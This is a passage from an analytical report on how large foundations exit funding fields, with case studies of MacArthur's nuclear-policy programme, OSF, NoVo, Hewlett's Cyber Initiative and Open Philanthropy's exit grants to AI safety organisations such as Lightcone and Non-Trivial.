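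The money that Just Impact steered from elsewhere better indicates whether it attracted successors. In its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for the year to August 2023, Just Impact calculated that other funders made more than $30 million in multi-year commitments on its advice during 2022. It also recommended $11.4 million in grants through a donor-advised fund, an account from which a charity makes grants on donors' advice. The following year's return reported just over $5 million in commitments for 2023 and just over $5 million in grants recommended through the fund.

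Some of the drop may have occurred because donors who made multi-year commitments in 2022 had no need to make new ones in 2023. Just Impact also reported these figures itself, and some of those donors might have given anyway. In the year to August 2024, it made $5 million in grants itself. Together with the donor-advised fund, the total was a little over $10 million, less than half of what Open Philanthropy had been giving in an average year. The spin-out kept an experienced team in the field and gave grantees several more years to adjust, but by 2024 Just Impact did not seem to have found a lasting replacement for its original funder.

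Some critics thought the exit came too late. Sempere (2022), in *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy’s Bet On Criminal Justice Reform*, estimated that the grants did distinctly less good than Open Philanthropy's global health grants, and argued that Open Philanthropy could have realised this sooner. In 2019, it had written that GiveWell's top charities were more cost-effective than many of its programmes in wealthy countries. At its average rate of giving, two more years of criminal justice grants cost about $43 million, nearly as much as the seed funding. Grantees benefited from that money, but could have prepared better if they had known in 2019 that an exit was coming.

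## Leaving a whole field

Just Impact had to look for new donors while the MacArthur Foundation, another large funder of criminal justice reform, was preparing to leave the field. MacArthur supplied about a quarter of American foundation money for this work between 2014 and 2018, according to Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down*. In 2021 it began telling grantees that its programme would end, and it planned to finish in 2025. An organisation that lost Open Philanthropy's support could therefore ask MacArthur for money for only a short time.

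### Why a field exit is harder on grantees

When a foundation drops one grantee, the other funders in the field can often replace the money, but they can't do this for every grantee at once. Suppose one foundation gives $16 million of the $40 million a field receives each year, and the other funders could add $3 million between them. If the foundation drops a single grantee that needs $500,000, the others can cover all of it. If the foundation leaves the field, they can replace less than a fifth of what it gave. Fundraising training and introductions will affect which grantees get the $3 million, but they increase the total only if they bring in donors from outside the field. Partial withdrawals, such as Good Ventures' in 2024, also leave grantees competing for limited replacement funding in each area the funder exits.

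A large funder often also pays for things the whole field uses, such as a conference, a journal or a fellowship for new graduates. If a conference costs $600,000 a year and the funder pays $450,000 of it, the 30 organisations that attend would each have to find another $15,000 to save it. They would have to do so in the same year that they are laying off staff, and each would prefer the others to pay. Specialists who lose their jobs at the same time also have trouble finding new ones in the field. Many will move to other work, and a donor who arrives three years later can't easily hire them back.

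Other funders may leave too, either because they trusted the largest foundation's judgement or because the same political or financial trouble has reached them.

### MacArthur and nuclear policy

MacArthur had funded work on nuclear weapons since the 1980s. In 2015 it made this work one of its "Big Bets", its large, time-limited programmes. The goal was to end production of weapons-usable nuclear material and eliminate the stockpiles by 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, a grantee's response to MacArthur's exit. Toma (2022) estimated in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* that MacArthur gave about $15 million a year, out of roughly $47 million from all private donors. Some of its grantees had few other large funders.

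MacArthur reviewed its nuclear programme in late 2020. ORS Impact, a consultancy it had hired to assess the work, found no "clear line of sight" to the programme's goals in the time available. Emma Belcher, who had led the programme for nearly a decade, left in 2020 to run another nuclear funder, the Ploughshares Fund. MacArthur emailed grantees in February 2021 to say it was leaving the field, then followed up with video calls. It made its last grants in 2022 and expected the projects to finish in 2024, so some grantees had about three years' notice before their funding ended.

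MacArthur spent about $30 million on these final "capstone" grants, twice what it had been giving in an average year. ORS Impact evaluated $25.7 million of them in *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024). Half of that money went to ten anchor organisations as flexible support, and the other half paid for bringing new people into the field, challenging the theory of nuclear deterrence, and studying the security risks of nuclear power as a climate solution.

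That second half is hard to defend as exit support. Two years was too short for much rigorous research, and a few grantees noticed that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because funding was limited and working conditions were poor. With the same money, MacArthur could have doubled its grants to the anchor organisations. Its staff may have thought the field needed new people and ideas more than it needed its existing institutions, but the newcomers needed jobs, and MacArthur was about to stop funding many of those jobs.

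MacArthur describes the results more positively than its evaluator, ORS Impact, does. The foundation's summary says that many core organisations "made progress on securing new funding". ORS Impact gave this part of the programme its top rating, "good progress", but also reported that fewer than half of the ten anchor organisations had found any replacement money. Most were worried about keeping up their current work, and a couple thought their organisation or the whole field was in crisis. MacArthur's summary leaves this out. The staff told ORS Impact that a foundation should plan the end concretely from the start and avoid ambiguous messages.

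Rachel Bronson of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists told Inside Philanthropy that she was grateful for three years to prepare, but found MacArthur's exit disruptive. John Tierney of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation had not expected the exit but called his organisation "very stable". The Arms Control Association was more vulnerable because MacArthur's $400,000 in general support covered a quarter of its $1.6 million budget. It asked why the foundation had not chosen a more achievable nuclear goal instead.

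The question was fair, because the review had found one goal out of reach, which is little evidence about the value of other nuclear work. MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, argued that a foundation that never ends programmes can't change with the times or take on new grantees. That is a good reason to leave some field, but it doesn't explain why MacArthur left this one. Palfrey also said he was confident that the foundation would still be in the peace and security field in some form, and Tierney was keeping "our channels open" in case MacArthur reconsidered. Grantees deciding whether to cut staff would have been better off without this hope of more funding.

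Toma expected a new donor, Longview Philanthropy, to fill much of the gap. It had announced a nuclear programme of about $10 million a year. The table shows what her figures imply if nobody else changed their giving.

| | Average, 2014–2020 | Expected to the end of 2023 | Expected after 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacArthur | $15M | $10M | $0 |
| Longview | – | $10M | $10M |
| All other private donors | $32M | $32M | $32M |
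| Total | $47M | $52M | $42M |

Toma still thought a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain" was very likely. She was trying to persuade new donors to fund the field, so she had reason to stress the danger. But a field can lose many people even if its total income falls by only a tenth, because new funders choose their own grantees and may not choose the ones that are short of money.

Funders have since tried to rebuild the field. In April 2025 the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation that had long worked alongside MacArthur, launched a consortium with Longview and others. It had up to $10.2 million for an initial two years, and Open Nuclear Network's *Reclaiming Relevance* describes it as a way to counter the decline in funding. The consortium received nearly 500 applications in its first round and chose 12 projects, worth $5.44 million, according to Carnegie Corporation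 of New York. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* page reports that the members had seen more than $68 million in promising proposals, so they funded about 8 percent of that amount. The unfunded proposals show how hard MacArthur's former grantees have to compete, but they don't measure the funding lost when MacArthur left, because applicants came from all over the world and many had probably never had a MacArthur grant.

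In January 2026 Carnegie announced $8.2 million in grants to 20 organisations, including funding for eight of the consortium's projects (*$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation*, 2026). Carnegie describes itself as the largest philanthropic funder of nuclear security, so unless it made other large nuclear grants that year, no single donor now gives as much as MacArthur did. Most of the 20 grants also fund a particular study, simulation or series of meetings, so they won't replace the kind of general support that the Arms Control Association lost.

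### Open Society Foundations

The Open Society Foundations (OSF), which George Soros founded, left several fields at once. In an internal memo in January 2021, OSF stopped new initiatives and temporarily limited each programme to 25 percent of its 2020 grant budget, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Major “Transformation” Underway at OSF*. Later that year the board decided to end or sharply reduce OSF's global work on public health, education, cities, undocumented migrant workers and several other subjects. OSF's regional offices could choose to continue any of this work.

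*Inside OSF's Radical Restructuring*, in Inside Philanthropy, reported that officials had recommended $200 million in tie-off grants. A later article in the same publication put the expected total at $400 million, about half of what OSF gave in a normal year. Both figures were plans. The grants were largely general support, and most lasted 12 to 18 months. More than half of OSF's ordinary grants had lasted less than a year, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Open Society Under Threat*, so many grantees may have received a longer final grant than they were used to. Most of these grants were still shorter than the two years or more that La Piana thinks an organisation often needs to replace lost money.

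OSF said that grantees had "ample time to plan ahead". The union representing its staff disagreed. It reported that employees at all levels had asked for a slower timetable so that they could leave fields responsibly, and that managers had refused. The union was also defending its members' jobs, but those members were the people who knew the grantees, and about 180 of them had already signed up for buyouts.

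A second round of cuts came after Soros's son Alexander became chair in December 2022. *Global LGBTQ+ orgs lose out in Open Society's restructuring* (Igoe, 2024) describes how OSF stopped funding LGBTQ+ groups outside the United States. It had given them an average of $7.2 million a year, more than any other foundation. OSF set up a unit for grantees that were losing support and gave them longer to spend their tie-off grants. It also worked with the Global Philanthropy Project, a network of funders, to estimate the funding gap it would leave.

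The network found that OSF had supplied 8 percent of the field's money. That is a smaller share than MacArthur's third, but particular groups can depend on a funder much more than its share of the field suggests. OSF made large multi-year grants to organisations that other donors avoided, and its president at the time, Mark Malloch-Brown, acknowledged that it was often their only funder. Alli Jernow of the Arcus Foundation, which supports many of the same groups, thought OSF had handled some parts of the exit well, but she expected small organisations to close and saw nobody replacing OSF's support for sex workers' advocacy.

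Government donors were pulling back at the same time. The Netherlands, the largest funder of LGBTQ+ rights, was planning to cut its foreign aid, and Sweden was ending its agreements with Swedish charities. Both were acting on new right-wing priorities at home rather than copying OSF, but grantees still lost alternative sources of funding. Malloch-Brown had said a few months earlier that he would be "astonished" if OSF gave up this funding, but by August 2024 it had ended its global LGBTQ+ grants.

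Even a large tie-off grant replaces only the money. European grantees and staff told Fortune (2023) that OSF had also provided legal research, communications advice and a voice in EU policymaking. OSF's staff had shrunk from around 2,000 to 500 by April 2025, according to Devex's *OSF’s new strategy bets on longer-term, more flexible funding*. Some of that expertise presumably moved to other organisations, but no outside evaluator seems to have tracked what happened to the staff or the grantees. The Global Philanthropy Project estimated the size of the gap but did not study how well the tie-off grants worked.

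### NoVo's change of direction

The NoVo Foundation gave its grantees almost no warning. Peter and Jennifer Buffett run it with money from Peter's father, the investor Warren Buffett. On 11 May 2020, early in the pandemic, they emailed NoVo's partners to say that the team working on adolescent girls' rights was leaving. NoVo would honour existing commitments but make only one-year grants from then on, according to Inside Philanthropy's *“Heartbroken and Stunned”*. It also laid off half of its roughly 36 staff and closed its programme on violence against girls and women.

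NoVo supplied 17 percent of American foundation funding for women's rights and services between 2016 and 2018. Its share of funding for the much narrower area of preventing gender-based violence was 96 percent, according to NCRP's *The foundation’s decision is the latest example of philanthropy abandoning Black women and girls*. NCRP, a philanthropy watchdog that was itself a NoVo grantee, does not explain how it defined that area, and a slightly broader definition might give a much lower figure. NCRP put the funding gap at about $95 million.

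Peter Buffett gave NoVo's side in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *NoVo Fund, Led by a Buffett Son, Criticized for Staff and Program Cuts* (2020). NoVo depends on yearly gifts of stock in Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, and the stock had lost a quarter of its value that year. Buffett also described a "philosophical shift", over more than a year, towards local farms, food co-ops and community projects, many of them near the couple's home in Kingston, New York. In Le Cornu and colleagues' terms, the exit was mostly organic, but NoVo's message to grantees made it sound forced.

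NoVo's figures for its giving were also unclear. Buffett told the Chronicle that NoVo would give about $270 million in 2020, more than the year before. In an earlier blog post, he had written that it planned to commit over $300 million over the next three to five years, which is little more than one year's giving at that rate. A grantee that read both could not tell whether NoVo's giving was growing or shrinking. Buffett conceded that the foundation could have explained itself better, and promised that anything coming to an end would be "wound down responsibly". Months later, NCRP wrote that grantees were still waiting for a plan for ending their grants.

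Two years after the announcement, leaders of Sanctuary for Families, a New York charity, described the effects in *Nonprofits Fighting Gender Violence Have Struggled Since Losing Buffetts’ Funding* (2022). NoVo had been the charity's largest foundation funder for more than a decade. Sanctuary had cut staff and frozen posts in its work with trafficking survivors. The Chicago Alliance Against Sexual Exploitation had narrowly avoided layoffs but couldn't afford to fill several vacancies. Its director called many organisations "massively destabilized", though she did not blame NoVo for having been almost the only funder in the field.

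These accounts come from charities that were appealing for donations, and no outside evaluation of NoVo's exit seems to exist. But they are more specific about harm than anything grantees said publicly about MacArthur. New money did reach the field, including large gifts to women's organisations from MacKenzie Scott and Melinda French Gates. The Collective Future Fund, a pooled fund that NoVo had helped to start, also continued with support from the Ford Foundation and others. With a year's notice, NoVo could have directed its grantees and some of its own money to this possible successor.

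### Hewlett's cyber programme

The Hewlett Foundation's Cyber Initiative had a time limit from the start, so its end was expected. Hewlett began in 2014 with $20 million to build independent expertise in cyber policy, which includes computer security, encryption and surveillance. It soon expanded the programme, and had spent $163.6 million when the programme closed at the end of 2023. Almost no other large foundation worked in the field.

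The *Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation* (2023), which Hewlett commissioned from the consultancy Informing Change, found that the field had become stronger and better connected. Hewlett had given $15 million each to MIT, Stanford and Berkeley at the beginning, and many interviewees were confident that such university programmes would last. But Informing Change could not tell whether the think tanks Hewlett had funded had enough money to survive. A university can hire permanent professors and charge students fees, while a think tank mostly has to find another donor.

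One grantee praised Hewlett for letting the organisation hire people "without the pressure of having to go out and immediately raise money". That freedom helped it do good work but gave it little practice at fundraising. Hewlett offered help with fundraising, and Informing Change thought more grantees would have used it if the foundation had told them plainly what each consultant could do. A Hewlett official said of other time-limited programmes that the end "doesn't really hit home" until staff begin discussing the final grant, and grantees may be slow to act for the same reason.

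Some interviewees thought Hewlett's large early grants had kept other funders away, a problem some funders had also described to Kibbe. These interviewees believed others would have joined if Hewlett had approached them as partners at the beginning. Informing Change also saw a reason to go first, since few foundations will take a risk on an unproven field. Hewlett could have done both, for instance by starting alone and seeking partners when it renewed the programme in 2017, with six years left.

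Like MacArthur, Hewlett took on new grantees while leaving the field. In 2022 and 2023 it gave four colleges that mainly serve minority students $5 million to $6 million each. Some interviewees wished it had done so earlier, because the colleges had missed years of meetings and contacts that other grantees had received.

In *Marking the end of the Cyber Initiative*, Hewlett concluded that the field "will persist and thrive" without it. Its evaluator had been much less sure about the think tanks. Hewlett was more cautious about its past influence, and admitted that it could not tell how much it had created the interest in cyber policy and how much it had benefited from interest that was growing anyway.

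The exit was partly temporary. In July 2026 the Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced $100 million through 2031 for work on the security risks of AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. Universities and think tanks can again receive grants, and the former director of the Cyber Initiative is leading the start-up phase. A think tank that survived the two-year gap may now have a funder again, but it could not have planned on that in 2023.

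### Can a generous exit save a field with no second large donor?

Peter Buffett hoped that others would pay once NoVo stepped back: "It's about time other people ponied up." A departure shows donors that a field needs money, but it doesn't make them care about the field. If no new funders had entered nuclear policy, private funding would have fallen from about $47 million a year to $32 million once MacArthur's capstone grants ran out. If MacArthur had spent $60 million on leaving instead of $30 million, funding would have fallen later or more gradually, but to the same level.

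Longview's planned $10 million a year would equal the whole capstone after three years and then continue. So recruiting one lasting donor is probably worth more for a foundation leaving a field like this than enlarging every grantee's final payment. Long public notice helps the foundation recruit donors and helps grantees plan. Toma addressed her report to prospective donors about 18 months before she expected the gap to open. The departing foundation could also set aside part of its exit budget to match newcomers' grants. Members of Carnegie's consortium can match each other's money, but each still decides what to fund, which may suit a donor who is curious about a field and wary of handing over control.

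The search for a successor may fail, leaving grantees with smaller final grants and no successor. A foundation that expects this can still protect what a smaller field will need most. For instance, a $10 million endowment could support a fellowship or a conference with about $500,000 a year indefinitely. The foundation could also pay for mergers. Toma, who has closed an organisation herself, thinks some nuclear groups should merge or wind down, and that funders sometimes keep favourites on "philanthropic life-support".

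Perhaps some fields should shrink. If MacArthur was right that its nuclear grants were achieving too little, replacing every dollar would have been a mistake. But a field that shrinks because its main donor has left doesn't necessarily lose its weakest work, because the organisations that survive are the ones with savings, wealthy board members or a fashionable subject. A departing funder knows the grantees better than most newcomers will, and can at least publish which work it would most like others to continue.

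### The limits of the evaluations

Both outside evaluations ended too early to show whether the grantees survived. Informing Change reported two months before Hewlett's programme closed, and ORS Impact finished its interviews in July 2024, in the last year of the capstone projects. Organisations still spending a final grant can describe their fundraising and their worries, but they don't yet know whether they will survive. Even Bennett and colleagues' surveys of India's HIV programmes ended before the worst funding interruptions.

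The departing foundations also paid for the evaluations, and ORS Impact had written the assessment that preceded MacArthur's decision to leave. Grantees had a reason to be polite, because a foundation that leaves may come back, as Hewlett did within three years.

It is hard to tell how much a careful exit helps, because nobody can observe how the same field would have fared under a worse one. NoVo's grantees seem to have suffered more than MacArthur's, but MacArthur's notice and its $30 million may not be the reason. NoVo left during a pandemic and, if NCRP's figure is even roughly right, had supplied a much larger share of its field's money. MacArthur's grantees were looking for donors while Russia's war in Ukraine was making nuclear risk harder to ignore. Any of these differences could matter as much as how the foundations behaved.

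Because American nonprofits file public tax returns, a later study could still inexpensively follow the income and payroll of every capstone grantee, including any that closed, for five years before and after MacArthur's exit. It could compare groups that had relied on MacArthur for a quarter of their budget with groups that had relied on it for 5 percent, to see whether dependent grantees did worse even with three years' notice. For the Arms Control Association, the starting point would be the $1.6 million budget and 11.5 full-time staff it reported in 2021.

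## Open Philanthropy's exit grants to AI safety organisations

Open Philanthropy has continued to fund AI safety but stopped supporting some organisations in the field. At least five of them received a tie-off grant that it labelled an "exit grant". These five grants total about $4.2 million, roughly 1 percent of what Open Philanthropy gave the field in 2025.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) does research, field-building and advocacy. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) is a right-leaning technology think tank that also works on AI safety. Lightcone Infrastructure runs online forums and a conference campus. FABRIC and Non-Trivial run programmes for talented young people. Open Philanthropy funded Lightcone, FABRIC and Non-Trivial as "capacity building", its term for bringing people into work on global catastrophic risks and supporting them in that work.

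| | CAIS | Lightcone | FAI | FABRIC | Non-Trivial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit grant | $1,866,559 | $370,000 | $423,500 | $582,000 | $916,374 |
| Date | October 2023 | 2023 | July 2024 | After February 2024 | April 2025 |
| Earlier support | April 2023, amount unknown | $4.5M over two years | June 2023, amount unknown | $1,436,000 and $500,000, each over two years | $315,894 and $1,264,691 in 2023 |
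| Period covered | About 12 months | Unknown | Unknown | About 12 months | 24 months |
| Reason on the grant page | None | None | None | None | None |
| Notice | Unknown | None, by Lightcone's account | Unknown | Unknown | Told before March 2025, with money for most of that year |
| Later funding | Unknown | Individual donors, some SFF money | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

CAIS and FAI were both still operating in 2025, though it is unclear who replaced Open Philanthropy's money. Lightcone is also still operating, on a much smaller budget than in 2022.

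### Exits without a published reason

The grant pages are a few sentences long. According to Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* (2023), CAIS received general support that would provide "approximately one year of operational support". That could mean enough to run the whole organisation for a year without other funding, or enough to replace Open Philanthropy's usual share while other donors paid the rest.

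Open Philanthropy had supported CAIS six months earlier, in April 2023. Other donors could see that it had changed its mind quickly, but they could not see why.

Open Philanthropy used to explain its exit grants in more detail. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Research — Exit Grant* reproduces the page for an older grant of $150,000 to Future of Research, a group that wants to improve how science works. The grant equalled one year of Open Philanthropy's previous support, which had been $300,000 over two years. Open Philanthropy wrote that it had paid less attention to science policy than it expected and did not feel able to evaluate the group's work properly. Another donor could tell from this that Open Philanthropy had lost interest in the subject and was not judging the group. The group's staff reviewed the page before publication.

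FABRIC, a camp organiser based in Czechia, received an exit grant of $582,000 for about one year, according to Good Ventures. The grant was general support, so FABRIC could spend it as it liked. Open Philanthropy had earlier given it $1,436,000 over two years, or $718,000 a year, so the exit grant was worth about four-fifths of a year's funding at that rate. If the other two-year grant of $500,000 ran at the same time, the exit grant was worth about three-fifths of a year's funding.

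Non-Trivial, which runs online research programmes for teenagers, published the reason for its exit itself. In *2024 review, 2025 plans, and funding gap for Non-Trivial*, it told potential donors that Good Ventures had stopped funding high school programmes, which left an "unexpected" gap. It had enough money to operate through most of 2025 but needed about $1 million for 2026. It also wanted another $360,000 by 1 March 2025 to take on 100 more students that year. It needed commitments early to keep its staff, and because it would start deciding on its programmes and partners in the second quarter of 2025.

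The post also quotes Non-Trivial's lead grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, who thought the programmes "meet OP's cost-effectiveness bar for this kind of outreach work" and wanted somebody to fund them. This is about as clear a reference as a departing funder can give. It also means Non-Trivial lost its main funder even though the person there who knew its work best would have kept funding it. FABRIC works with a similar age group and may have lost its funding for the same reason, but Open Philanthropy did not say so.

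The April 2025 exit grant provided $916,374 over two years, or about $458,000 a year, according to Good Ventures' *Non-Trivial — Exit Grant* (2025). That is less than half of what Non-Trivial said it needed for 2026. If Non-Trivial could spend the money faster, the grant would last about eleven months at full size. Otherwise it had to find new donors or shrink. Longterm Wiki's *Funding for online programs helping an additional 100 gifted high-schoolers research global problems* lists an October 2024 grant of $394,000 from the EA Infrastructure Fund, a smaller funder. That grant was for 100 extra students, so it probably helped with the 2025 funding gap but not the much larger one for 2026.

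FAI's case shows why it matters whether a funder explains its exit. Good Ventures' *Foundation for American Innovation — Exit Grant* (2024) gives the grant's purpose, policy research and advocacy on AI safety, but no reason for the exit. Good Ventures made the grant in July 2024, soon after announcing that it would leave several sub-causes. A few months later, people in the field were arguing about whether Open Philanthropy avoided conservative groups.

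Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, made that accusation in an EA Forum discussion called *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*.... One reply was "This is false." Others cited older grants, including three to the Niskanen Center for work on immigration and one in 2021 to a criminal justice project of the American Conservative Union. Habryka had an AI model check the list of 2024 grants and found no counterexample. The FAI grant is technically a counterexample, but it was an exit grant, so it does little to refute the claim.

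Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI policy at Open Philanthropy, gave a different explanation in *lukeprog's Quick takes*. He wrote that millions of dollars were available for right-of-centre policy groups working on catastrophic AI risk, but that after years of searching his team had found only a few good enough to recommend. Both explanations are compatible with the FAI grant. A donor thinking of replacing Open Philanthropy would want to know which is right, because a funder's political worries are not evidence about the quality of FAI's research.

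### Lightcone's first exit: a refusal after six months

Lightcone's exit is much better documented, mainly because Habryka has written about it at length. But Open Philanthropy's staff have said little in public about their dealings with Lightcone, so Habryka is the only source for what they told it in private.

Lightcone runs LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish and discuss their work, and the more specialised AI Alignment Forum. It also built the software that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses for its grant rounds. After the pandemic it rented offices in Berkeley, then bought a hotel there for $16.5 million. It spent about $6 million renovating the hotel and opened it as a conference campus called Lighthaven.

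Open Philanthropy, SFF and, in 2022, the FTX Future Fund paid for most of Lightcone's work, according to *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*, an EA Forum discussion. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure — General Support* describes one commitment of $4.5 million over two years. Pollock, in *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us about the effective altruism community's ecosystem and funding*, puts Open Philanthropy's total at over $8 million. FTX's money disappeared in November 2022, so Lightcone depended more on the other two funders when it next asked Open Philanthropy for support.

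Habryka described Lightcone's funding request in the comments on *An update from Good Ventures* (2024), Alexander Berger's post announcing the withdrawal from several sub-causes. Six months into the process, Habryka still expected to explain Lightcone's plans and needs when Open Philanthropy told him, "out of the blue", that it would fund only LessWrong. It had not yet asked how much the other projects would cost. Habryka's best guess was that Open Philanthropy's staff had never properly considered them, or had dismissed them early.

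One of the projects was Lightspeed Grants, a faster way for donors to fund work on catastrophic risks. Jaan Tallinn was the main funder of its first round, according to *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)*, and about five evaluators judged the applications. Lightcone wanted Open Philanthropy to pay for development and operations, but did not ask for money to give away. Habryka hoped the system would eventually attract donors besides Tallinn. He also said that Open Philanthropy's staff, and people close to them, had discouraged him for years from working on Lightspeed and SFF.

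The refusal itself is easy to defend. Another commenter thought it natural for Tallinn to pay for a system that was helping to give away his money, and doubted that a project funded by Open Philanthropy would make the field's funding more diverse. Habryka agreed that it was "not a crazy decision" to leave these projects to Tallinn. His stronger complaint was that Lightcone could have spent the six months looking for other money.

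The grant page confirms the main outcome. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to Lightcone totalling $2,960,000 over two years. Of this, $2,590,000 was for LessWrong and "exploratory work on new projects", and the remaining $370,000 was the exit grant for everything else. Habryka's summary leaves out the funding for exploratory work. The larger grant came to almost $1.3 million a year, enough to cover LessWrong's running costs, which Habryka later estimated at a little over $1 million a year.

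The $370,000 exit grant looks small next to Lightcone's spending, which, according to Habryka, fell from $8 million a year to $3 million during 2023. The grant would have covered that $5 million annual difference for 27 days. Open Philanthropy did not cause the whole drop, since FTX had collapsed and some of the earlier spending may have been one-off. But even if Open Philanthropy caused only a fifth of the drop, the grant would have covered that share for less than five months.

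Open Philanthropy may have had a good reason to treat LessWrong differently. Its 2023 survey asked people doing useful work in its priority areas what had helped them. In the partial results Habryka published, about 40 mentioned LessWrong, not counting the essays of its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and about 15 mentioned Lightcone's other projects. The offices alone had cost around $3 million to run, several times LessWrong's annual budget, so LessWrong was much better value on those numbers. However, the survey covered 2020 to early 2023, so it could not measure Lighthaven, which had barely opened, or Lightspeed, which had not started.

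Moskovitz replied to Habryka in the same thread. He said he was sorry to hear that Open Philanthropy might have discouraged Lightcone from finding more donors for the field, agreed that they had "lost valuable time and energy", and accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for it. When FTX appeared, he had thought the field would soon have a plurality of donors. Neither he nor Berger disputed the six-month delay in the thread, though Moskovitz did not handle the application and may not have known about it.

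### Lightcone's second exit: the end of support for LessWrong

By the time of that exchange, in June 2024, Lightcone had also lost the rest of its support. Habryka had concluded from an email that Open Philanthropy could no longer recommend any grant to Lightcone, including for LessWrong. He called the new policy "more of a blacklist" than a choice of fewer priorities, because Lightcone worked on AI safety, which Good Ventures was still funding.

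Moskovitz partly accepted the description. He wrote that he had needed to draw the lines in "broad strokes" because he could not know every grantee and could not separate himself from responsibility for what they did. He would rather give up some valuable work than remain responsible for the community around LessWrong. Habryka thought the original announcement should have made this clearer but did not consider it dishonest. He later developed his criticism in the podcast *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (2025). Its hosts warned that it was "pretty one sided" and had invited Open Philanthropy to respond.

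This second exit had no grant labelled as an exit grant. The money for LessWrong was part of a two-year commitment from 2023, so it was due to last into 2025, about a year after the email. That is a reasonable notice period if Lightcone was spending at the planned rate. But when Lightcone appealed to the public for money in late 2024, it had only about $200,000 in the bank, less than a month's spending at $3 million a year.

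### How Lightcone replaced the money

Individual donors had kept Lightcone going in 2023. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and Jed McCaleb each gave $1 million. The blogger Scott Alexander gave $100,000 and Patrick LaVictoire $50,000. The four gifts total almost six times the exit grant.

In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* (2024), Habryka asked readers for $3 million to cover the next twelve months, and explained why the usual funders could not help. He had been a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund for years, so Lightcone had never applied to it or to the EA Infrastructure Fund, which belongs to the same organisation. Roughly half of SFF's recommenders could not recommend Lightcone because they were friends with its staff, and SFF's procedure gives an applicant less money when some recommenders cannot vote.

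FTX's bankruptcy had made this worse. The FTX estate sued Lightcone over the money it had received, and Tallinn and an associated organisation provided $1.7 million for the settlement, mostly as an advance. Until Lightcone has repaid $1.29 million, Tallinn expects to pay only half of whatever SFF's panel recommends for Lightcone, so the panel would have to recommend a total of $2.58 million before Lightcone received the full amount again.

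Habryka roughly estimated that, compared with 2022, two-thirds of Lightcone's funding sources had gone, another sixth would go towards the FTX debt, and one-sixth was left. An outsider who saw only the $370,000 exit grant would not guess this, but Open Philanthropy could have learned most of it by asking which other funders Lightcone could realistically turn to.

Habryka also argued that Lightcone's funders had not lost faith in its work. He was asking for donations, so he had an incentive to say this, but his claim is more believable because Open Philanthropy's own grantmaker said much the same about Non-Trivial. He also cited Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, which estimated that LessWrong had cost $46 per unit of impact, compared with $88 for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Only one organisation, a largely volunteer-run summer programme, had a lower cost per unit.

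Income from Lighthaven also helped. Habryka expected about $2.8 million in event revenue over the following year. Few AI safety groups own something they can rent out, and a research group that lost the same grants could not have raised money this way.

Lightcone still relies on public appeals. Its next one, *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, had raised $1,457,155 of a $2 million goal by June 2026. Most of the money is for LessWrong and related projects. Lightcone has survived for three years since the first exit, but Habryka has had to spend a good part of that time asking for money.

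### Money that came back

In 2026 Moskovitz began funding grants made through Lightcone's system after all. Manifund lists him among the first funders of Lightcone Commons, which Habryka announced that year, along with Tallinn, the Long-Term Future Fund and others. The programme uses the same process as SFF and is meant to take less of everyone's time, with four rounds planned each year. Manifund expected it to give away about $20 million in 2026.

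So Moskovitz was using a method that Open Philanthropy had declined to help develop three years earlier. In the meantime, Lightspeed had closed to new work, which Habryka attributed largely to Open Philanthropy cutting off funding. Moskovitz's money goes to the applicants whom the evaluators choose and does not pay for LessWrong, so this is not a resumed grant. In October 2025, Good Ventures also reopened some of the areas it had left, including digital minds, but that did not automatically restore funding to any particular grantee.

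### Support that ended without a label

Support for LessWrong, an AI safety project, ended with no exit grant on the public record. The same may be true of Rethink Priorities' research on digital sentience. A commenter on *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures* who was familiar with Rethink Priorities' finances thought the 2024 policy had cost it significant funding for this work, but called that estimate speculative. Rethink Priorities had raised some replacement money but had no long-term commitments.

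This loss is not visible in Good Ventures' *Grants Database*, which lists a grant of $19,352 to Rethink Priorities for a strategy workshop in September 2024, after the policy changed. Someone checking the database would see that recent grant and conclude that Good Ventures still supported the organisation.

A grantee may have received exit funding even if none of its grants was labelled an exit grant, because an ordinary renewal can serve as the last grant, as it does at the Hewlett Foundation.

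### What the grants database can show

The copy of the database that includes that workshop grant has 2,161 entries. Each gives the grant's name, organisation, topic, date and amount. No column lists refusals, the length of a grant or whether the funder expects to renew it. The descriptions include some of this information, but FAI's page, for instance, doesn't give the grant's length.

Few of the listed grants are labelled as exit grants. Good Ventures lists ten capacity-building grants between March and June 2025, and only Non-Trivial's has the label. None of the 25 grants listed on Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* page in late 2025 is labelled this way. This could mean that Open Philanthropy seldom stopped funding a grantee, or that it seldom made an exit grant when it did.

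Open Philanthropy's database contains only grants that it made, so it can't show how many organisations lost funding without an exit grant. Suppose a funder drops twenty organisations. It gives five of them a labelled exit grant, tells another five that their next renewal is the last, and gives the other ten nothing. The database will show five exit grants and five ordinary renewals. Every exit that a reader can identify will have come with an exit grant, so the funder will appear to give one every time, although half the organisations got no final funding.

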